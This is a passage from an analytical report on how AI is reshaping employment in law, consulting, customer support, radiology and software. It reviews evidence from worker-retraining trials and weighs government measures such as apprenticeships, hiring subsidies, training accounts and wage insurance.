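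Courts and professional bodies limit how much of their work lawyers can hand over to AI. A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court must sign it, and the signature certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance requires lawyers to check AI output as carefully as the task demands and to protect clients' secrets. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, which pushes firms to pass savings on to clients, although a firm can avoid this by agreeing on a fixed fee.

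These rules require a lawyer but not a first-year associate, so they protect partners better than beginners. US legal services employed 1.245 million people in July 2026, 1.8% more than a year earlier, according to FindLaw, but fewer of the 2025 graduates found jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers. This fits the split between partners and associates that Lichtenberg described, but the evidence is weak so far. LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* reports that the country added 18,757 lawyers between 2024 and 2025, helped by the strongest entry-level market in years, so the decline in hiring may be limited to large firms.

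Lawyers' median pay rose 5.6% between May 2024 and May 2025, from $151,160 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Lawyers*) to $159,670 (BLS summary of legal occupations). Over the same year, pay rose 3.0% for all workers and 3.1% for paralegals, who do research, drafting and filing for lawyers. BLS projected that employment of lawyers would grow 4% between 2024 and 2034. Its previous round of projections had growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals (*AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, 2025).

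Management consultants also sell judgement, but they don't need a licence to practise. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) tested GPT-4 by randomly giving it to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced much better work. The study also included a task designed so that the model would get it wrong, which required combining a company's figures with easily missed details from interviews. Consultants without AI got it right 84% of the time, about 19 percentage points more often than those with AI.

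The consultants could solve that task, but many stopped trying when the model gave them a plausible answer. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4 and might now get the same task right, but any worker who moves up to checking AI has the same problem of knowing when to distrust it. This has not yet visibly changed the job outlook. Singulariki's *Job outlook* repeats a BLS projection of 8.8% growth between 2024 and 2034 for management analysts, the category that includes consultants.

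### How well the theory fits

The table compares the four occupations with software. None of these studies estimates a price elasticity, so that column is a judgement based on how customers have behaved.

| Occupation | Elasticity of demand | Who is accountable | Higher-level tasks | How beginners enter | BLS projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Probably above 1 | The employer; no licence | Yes, deciding and designing | Junior jobs, now harder to get | +10.2%, 2025–35 |
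| Radiologists | Unclear; scans are rising for several reasons | A licensed physician, for every scan | Yes, consultation and procedures | Five to six years in a training post | +5%, 2024–34 |
| Interpreters and translators | High for translated text, lower for human translation | Usually the client; courts often require certification | Some, such as localisation | Degree, then small freelance jobs | +2%, 2025–35 |
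| Customer support | Probably low | The employer | Few | Short training on the job | −5.3%, 2025–35 |
| Lawyers | Probably high for people who can't afford one now | A licensed lawyer, who signs | Yes, advice, strategy and advocacy | Law school, bar exam, then associate work | +4%, 2024–34 |

Customer support fits the theory best. People contact a company when something has gone wrong, so making support cheaper creates little extra demand. The work also has few higher-level tasks, and no rule requires a person to reply. The theory predicts that jobs will disappear under these conditions, and they have. Radiology is nearly the opposite in its higher-level tasks and its rules on human involvement, and it has a shortage of radiologists.

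Exposure to AI explains the differences much less well. TechInformed reports that customer service is in the highest of four exposure categories that the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced in August 2026, but so are web developers and about 200 other occupations. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high rating is not a forecast of job losses. The underlying measures also treat tasks as independent, so they leave out bottlenecks, a serious omission for a job like a radiologist's.

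When translation became cheap, customers wanted far more of it, but software supplied most of the increase without a translator, so translation doesn't fit the simple demand formula. Bessen expects growth in software jobs to end when the same thing happens in software development. Insurers' rules prevent software from replacing radiologists in this way, but only the difficulty of the remaining work prevents it from replacing developers.

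Median pay in customer support rose 4.5% between the 2024 and 2025 figures, from $42,830 to $44,770, while employment fell. The rise is surprising because the assistant in the field study helped beginners perform like experienced agents, which should let more people qualify for the job and lower pay. But Autor and Thompson's model predicts rising pay and falling employment when a tool removes the easy tasks, and chatbots may now answer the simple questions and leave the difficult ones to people. The median would also rise if companies had cut their worst-paid jobs and given nobody a raise. destinationCRM's *AI Is Causing a Major Shift in Customer Service* reports that pay has been flat since mid-2025.

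Paralegals don't fit this pattern. They need no licence, and much of their work is the research and drafting that AI did well in the trials. Yet their number rose from 367,220 in May 2024 (*Paralegals and Legal Assistants*) to 392,880 a year later (WageDex, *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*). Both figures come from BLS survey data. A 7% rise in a year is surprisingly large for a survey that pools three years of responses. Law firms may be giving paralegals AI tools and work that associates used to do, or the rise may be partly noise.

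Beginners also fare differently across these occupations, and the theory explains less of this difference. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* studied 5,414 multinational firms, using the scheduled reviews of their software contracts, which affected when each firm adopted Copilot. After a year, adopters were hiring 29% fewer technical workers each quarter. Their demand shifted towards experienced people and towards jobs that combine some coding with design. The study found no effect on departures or on total technical staff, which falls only slowly when firms cut hiring.

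A software firm can cut junior hiring as soon as juniors' output is no longer worth their pay. A hospital's trainee radiologists keep reading scans under supervision even if software could do a first read more cheaply, because the profession requires years of training before anyone can practise alone. Law falls in between, since law school and the bar exam are compulsory but on-the-job training depends on firms wanting associates. If the work that trains beginners is also the work AI does best, beginners will keep getting that training mainly where someone other than their employer requires it.

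## Retraining trials and skills policy

A 50-year-old administrator whose employer is moving to the cloud needs time to learn new methods, preferably while still earning. A 22-year-old graduate who can't get a first job in software may already know those methods but lack the judgement the administrator has built up over years, and needs somewhere to acquire it. Most of the rigorous research on retraining covers adults who have lost a job or earn little, and hardly any of it follows people moving up within a skilled occupation.

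### Short courses for jobs that employers want to fill

In sectoral training, an organisation finds out which jobs local employers struggle to fill, screens applicants, trains them for those jobs and helps them get hired. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examined four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. In the three where training lasted a year or less, people offered a place earned 14% to 39% more than the control group in the second year.

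Earnings gains from earlier US training programmes tended to fade, but those from WorkAdvance and Project Quest lasted. WorkAdvance, which ran at four sites, still raised earnings by 12% after six years, and Project Quest, which trains people for health-care jobs, raised them by 15% in the eleventh year. Participants earned more mainly because they had better-paid jobs, as the control groups were soon about as likely to be working. Two WorkAdvance sites began by placing people in jobs straight away and later switched to training them first. Katz and colleagues take the results of that switch as a sign that the training itself mattered, not only the screening and job placement.

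The most relevant site is Per Scholas in the Bronx, which teaches IT. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) describes a trial with 700 applicants who were unemployed or in low-wage jobs. The 15-week course prepared them for certificates in computer repair and networking, and for jobs such as help-desk technician. In the seventh and eighth years, applicants given a place earned 14% to 15% more than the control group, or over $5,000 a year. In the ninth and tenth years, the difference was 5% to 6% and no longer statistically significant. Over the decade, they earned about $42,000 more than the control group. The course costs about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the long-term follow-ups.

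The gap narrowed between the eighth and tenth years because the control group's average earnings rose by about $7,200, while the trainees' rose by about $3,700. Many US employers were short of staff in those years, which may have made it easier for people without certificates to get good jobs. The estimates also become less precise over time, so some of the narrowing could be due to chance.

Few programmes do as well as Per Scholas. CLEAR's *Employment and earnings effects WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, a review for the US Department of Labor, found no significant effect on earnings in the seventh year at any of the other three WorkAdvance sites. A government that copied the model elsewhere could easily get the results of the average site instead of the best one.

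Like studies of cloud adopters, trials of individuals can also overstate the overall benefit of retraining, because a trainee may take a job that someone in the control group would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Crépon and others, which found substantial displacement when unemployment was high but not when it was low. Sectoral programmes try to avoid displacement by choosing occupations with plenty of vacancies, which no longer include entry-level software jobs.

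### Ten years after losing a job to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a US programme for workers whose employers cut jobs because of imports or offshoring. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. The Department of Labor assigned each group's application to an investigator, and some investigators approved more applications than others, so similar groups could get different decisions by luck. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used these differences to make a comparison close to a randomised trial, following about 300,000 workers through census records.

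Workers who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they studied. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and the rest came from working more. But the yearly gain shrank, and by the tenth year both groups earned the same.

Hyman attributes the fading gains to the new skills becoming obsolete. Part of the evidence is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. Most of the courses led to vocational qualifications and took less time than a college degree. A gain that lasts ten years covers the rest of a working life for someone who retrains at 55, but only about a third of it for someone who retrains at 35, so the younger worker may have to retrain again.

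The programme was expensive, at about $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits. Hyman estimates that this spending returned between zero and 9.1% a year and considers that a lower bound. In the areas with the highest unemployment, retraining made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving a declining trade or place, and few of these workers can have moved up a layer of abstraction in their existing jobs.

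### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

The main US retraining programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Caseworkers at public job centres decide who gets a funded course, and everyone else gets job-search help. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, matched about 108,000 trainees with people who had received only job-search help. The people in each pair had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation, had similar AI exposure, and were as close as possible in age, education and location.

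Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers in the nine months after the programme. Those aiming for another job with high AI exposure gained about $1,040, or 29% less. The smaller gain is discouraging for people hoping to retrain for more work with AI, but trainees chose their own target jobs, so those who aimed for exposed work may have differed in other ways. The exposure measure dates from 2017 and most of the records are older than ChatGPT, so for much of the period a job with high exposure was often just a routine office job.

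A later version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, with records extended to 2024, finds that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. It attributes this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and secondarily to courses that teach skills for working with AI. The first version also linked the high recent returns to an unusually tight labour market. If that is right, the same courses will do less for people who finish them when firms are hiring fewer beginners.

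These findings may not apply to programmers. The most exposed trainees had often been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, according to a Harvard Gazette interview with one of the researchers (2025). Legal and computing workers ranked near the top of an index that combines a move into more exposed work with higher pay, but mostly because of the move.

A much larger analysis, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), had less encouraging results. It examined more than 23 million records from the same programme between 2017 and 2023 and found that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. Where their pay rose, it may only have been recovering from an unusually low point.

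The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Hyman and colleagues count fewer than 1.7 million occupational training spells between 2012 and 2023, so most of the 23 million records in the larger analysis must belong to people who went to a US job centre and received other services, such as job-search help. The studies also measure exposure differently, one by how suitable the work is for machine learning and the other by how routine it is. Comparing trainees with similar people who got no course is the better test of training.

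Many exposed workers may manage without retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by characteristics that help people change jobs. Of the 34.7 million US workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. The other nearly 11 million are less well placed, and a retraining budget would probably do more for them than for software engineers.

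### No good trial of cloud retraining

There seems to be no rigorous evaluation of retraining systems administrators for the cloud, or of the certificates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. People with a cloud certificate may well earn more than people without one, but they are also more likely to be ambitious or to work for an employer that already uses the cloud. The Per Scholas trials are the closest substitute, but they tested training low-income people for entry-level IT jobs.

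A good trial would be fairly easy to design. An employer or government with more applicants than places could assign places by lottery, then follow all the applicants, including those who leave computing, for at least five years. The trial should also test whether a course works better with a paid project at the end, because former Flash developers learned mainly from paid work and firms took about four years to learn to use the cloud efficiently.

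### Why firms train too few beginners

The firm that pays to train a beginner may not be the one that benefits, which Katz and colleagues describe as a poaching problem. Suppose a junior developer costs $70,000 a year and does $70,000 worth of simple work, after subtracting the time that senior colleagues spend helping. The firm trains the junior at no net cost. If AI can do so much of the simple work that the junior's contribution falls to $50,000 a year, two years of training cost the firm $40,000.

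The investment can still be profitable. If a trained developer produces $20,000 a year more than they earn and stays for three years, the firm gets back $60,000. But if half of its trainees leave for a competitor as soon as they are useful, the firm can expect only $30,000 per trainee, which is less than the training cost. Training is still worthwhile overall because the competitor gains what the first firm loses, but each firm would prefer that another firm do it.

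Juniors could in theory solve this by accepting lower pay while they learn, since they benefit later, but many can't afford to, and few 22-year-olds can judge which employers will train them. Katz and colleagues cite both obstacles, lack of credit and lack of information, as reasons people get too little training even when its benefits exceed its cost.

AI may have exposed a poaching problem that already existed. When juniors' work was worth their wages from the start, a firm didn't need to think about who would benefit from their training. If firms stop hiring juniors, experienced developers should eventually become scarce and expensive, which would make training attractive again. But training a senior developer takes years, so the shortage would last for years after firms noticed it.

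### What Korean engineers and students said

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. One senior, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. The founder asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription" (roughly $70). But the founder had learned the trade by doing that kind of minor work as a student, and said that who will become the next senior is a serious problem that nobody has solved.

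That comment comes close to describing the poaching problem, but Yu and Moon emphasise a different cause, which is that seniors can't easily see what juniors are missing. The seniors assumed that juniors would get hands-on experience somewhere and add AI to it, but the students said they no longer got that experience even at university. One student started a course by doing the assignments without ChatGPT, but gave that up because everyone else was using it and getting nearly perfect scores. The same student got equal grades in two related courses, but felt that one had taught machine learning and the other had taught how to use GPT.

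In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with AI learned less about a new library, which makes these accounts more believable. But a sample of 14 people from the researchers' own networks can't show how common the problem is. The younger group had not yet started work, so the study has no direct evidence from junior employees. One senior at a large company said juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra. Yu and Moon suggest, only as a hypothesis, that formal training programmes protect juniors in large firms.

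One team redesigned the first weeks of the job so that new recruits start with a change as small as adding a missing full stop to a live product, and take it through review and release themselves. Their tasks then grow until the team asks them to find a problem and solve it. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the firm is paying for the recruit to learn, but nobody has measured whether this approach works.

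Yu and Moon compare this with aviation, where US regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and with nuclear power, where operators must train regularly on simulators. Both measures apply to people who already have the job. A similar rule for software might keep senior developers able to read code, but it wouldn't make companies hire junior developers.

### Graduates without jobs and courses without students

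Recent US graduates in computer science and computer engineering have an unemployment rate of about 7.1%, according to an Associated Press analysis described in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute this partly to the large number of students who chose computing during the boom, when employers made offers to people who hadn't applied.

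The unemployment rate also excludes graduates who take any job they can get. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that people with degrees in AI-exposed subjects are taking lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. This fits the payroll records, which show that employers have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs.

何 (2026), in *AI 衝擊美國入門職位 電腦科學畢業生就業承壓*, reports that enrolment in computer and information science programmes at US four-year colleges fell by 8.4% in spring 2026. A decade of strong growth had raised the number of computer science and computer engineering graduates to about 362,000 by 2024.

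A smaller intake might bring the number of graduates closer to the number of jobs, but it could also leave too few graduates. Most people who start a degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030, but they are choosing based on the job market of 2025 and 2026. Students who avoided radiology after Hinton's warning missed a profession that is now short of staff. 何 also reports that Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, expects a shortage of mid-level staff within a few years unless companies invest in beginners.

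Universities are responding with internships at particular businesses and more training in AI tools. Jack Zemke, a Tulane University student, had sent out hundreds of applications without success. Then an employee of a civil engineering firm, who wanted somebody to promote AI there, heard about an AI search tool Zemke had worked on in a group project. Colleges told Hollingsworth and Forster that smaller businesses like this one are hiring more of their graduates, while large technology companies are hiring fewer. That is good for employment, but a graduate who is the only technical person in an office has no senior developer to learn from. Nicholas Mattei, a computer science teacher at Tulane, says companies now expect new recruits to start at a middle level.

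The best-tested training for beginners combines classes with real work. Year Up gives low-income Americans aged 18 to 24 six months of training, mostly for IT and finance jobs, and then a six-month internship with an employer. In a trial with 2,544 people, it raised earnings in the seventh year by 30%, or $8,251. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Year Up’s Original Model* finds no sign that the effect was shrinking. *Benefits That Last*, by the trial's evaluator, Abt Associates, estimates that over those seven years the program returned $2.46 to society for every dollar it cost.

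Year Up's participants did their internships before AI coding tools existed, when interns had plenty of simple work. The programme also works with a carefully chosen group. Even so, it deals with the poaching problem more directly than a classroom course, because the employer gets six months to see what a beginner can do before deciding whether to hire them.

### Five kinds of government measure

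| Measure | US | UK | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy courses | 2025 presidential order on AI education in schools | Target of training 10 million workers by 2030 | AI Act duty on firms to train staff who use AI, from February 2025 | Subsidised courses |
| Apprenticeships | 2025 goal of a million new apprentices | Levy of 0.5% on large employers' pay bills since 2017 | Mostly left to member states | Work-study programmes |
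| Hiring subsidies | Tax credit for some disadvantaged groups, authorised to the end of 2025 | No employer payroll tax on most pay for under-21s and for apprentices under 25 | Mostly national schemes | Salary support for mid-career recruits, and traineeships for new graduates |
| Individual training accounts | Vouchers for approved jobseekers | Loans for shorter courses from 2027 | 2022 recommendation to member states; France credits most workers with €500 a year | S$500 from age 25 and a further S$4,000 from age 40 |
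| Wage insurance | Older workers displaced by trade; closed to new groups since 2022 | None | No EU-wide scheme | None |

AI literacy courses are based on the assumption that people are held back because they can't use the tools. That may be true of a small engineering firm that needs someone to explain AI, but it is probably not true of computing graduates, who got used to AI at university and still can't find work. Some people may also need the courses to use AI safely, but that is a different aim from helping them move into higher-level work.

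Apprenticeship and levy policies are based on the assumption that firms train too little because other firms share the benefit. A levy is sensible in principle because firms that train nobody still have to pay. In the UK, however, employers could spend the money on courses for existing staff, and the number of new apprentices fell sharply in the levy's first full year. In January 2026 the government stopped funding most master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over to spend more on the young. Year Up provides the best evidence for combining work and study, although it is not an apprenticeship and no levy funds it.

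Hiring subsidies are based on the assumption that a beginner costs a firm more than they produce. In the earlier example, the firm expected to lose $10,000 on each trainee, so a subsidy of $5,000 a year for two years would let it break even. However, the government would also pay for people whom firms would have hired anyway. If the subsidy raised hiring from 80 juniors to 100, each extra job would cost the government $50,000. Age limits can also exclude beginners. In Britain, the payroll tax exemption doesn't cover a 22-year-old graduate hired as a junior developer unless the job is an apprenticeship. There seems to be no good trial of a hiring subsidy for software jobs.

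Individual training accounts are based on the assumption that workers know what to learn but can't pay for it. Hyman and colleagues found gains that support paying for courses, but caseworkers had approved the trainees, whereas someone with an account usually chooses alone. Lost income is also often a larger cost than tuition. The workers in Hyman's trade study gave up about $10,000 of income to retrain, much more than most accounts contain. Singapore therefore also pays an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month to people aged 40 and over who study full time.

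Wage insurance requires no assumptions about skills. It pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, which encourages them to return to work quickly. The US version paid half the difference to workers aged 50 or older, up to $10,000 over two years, but only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A systems administrator earning a typical $96,800 would still earn too much to qualify after a 40% pay cut. Hyman's trade study measures the effect of retraining with extended benefits, so it can't show whether wage insurance would work better.

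Most of these measures would help the administrator more than the graduate, or would help neither. Only apprenticeships and hiring subsidies give a firm a reason to take on a beginner, and governments often aim those at people without degrees.

### What to teach

Teaching current tools is appealing, since an AI project got Zemke a job. Per Scholas also changed its course between its two trials, from repairing and refurbishing computers to a wider range of IT skills, and raised earnings in both. Katz and colleagues think this willingness to follow demand may be one reason it succeeded.

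Knowledge of particular tools loses its value, though. Administrators who learned only Amazon's cloud in 2017 later found that a shrinking share of vacancies listed it alone, and coding agents have changed even faster. Hyman's trade study found fading gains only where courses were short, which suggests a similar trade-off between getting a job soon and keeping the benefit of training.

Fundamentals, specification and review should stay useful longer, because people need them to supervise any agent. One of the Korean seniors said that generating code with AI took very little effort, while checking it still took a lot. But no trial seems to compare a curriculum built around these skills with one built around tools. Bennett and colleagues' trial in India, which has not reported results, may at least show how much coding knowledge helps people who start from a vague request instead of an exact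 specification.

For now, the best argument for teaching fundamentals first is that they are hard to learn later. A competent programmer can learn to use a new coding agent in weeks, and employers have good reason to teach it. Learning to debug takes much longer, and a busy employer is unlikely to wait. A university could have first-year students write and debug programs without AI, then later have them look for hidden faults in code written by an agent.

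It would also have to change how it grades. When professors grade on a curve, students who work without AI fall behind those who use it, so even students who want to struggle with a problem themselves are under pressure to use AI. Supervised exams would remove most of that pressure. Yu and Moon suggest making a course compulsory if AI can't meet its learning objectives for the student.

### If AI also takes the higher-level work

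All of these policies depend on there being higher-level jobs to train for, because training can help people qualify but can't create demand for their work. BLS projects only about one new database architect job for every twelve database administrators, so if a course qualified all the administrators for these jobs, the extra competition would lower architects' pay.

AI could also take over the higher-level work before the training has paid for itself. The firm in the earlier example spends $40,000 over two years and needs another two to earn it back, even if nobody leaves. If an agent can do the trained developer's job by the fourth year, a firm that refused to hire juniors will have made the right decision for itself. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over experts at choosing experiments is some evidence that this could happen, although that contest had much clearer scoring than most software decisions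 do. In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines can do everything that people can, retraining cannot restore wages, and people need another source of income.

A government doesn't know whether or when that will happen. Stopping training now would be a costly mistake if developers are still in demand in 2035, as BLS expects. If the work does disappear, a government loses less money on short courses and paid internships, because they take months instead of years. But the gains from short courses seem to fade soonest, so a government that chooses them to limit its risk should expect to pay for retraining more than once.
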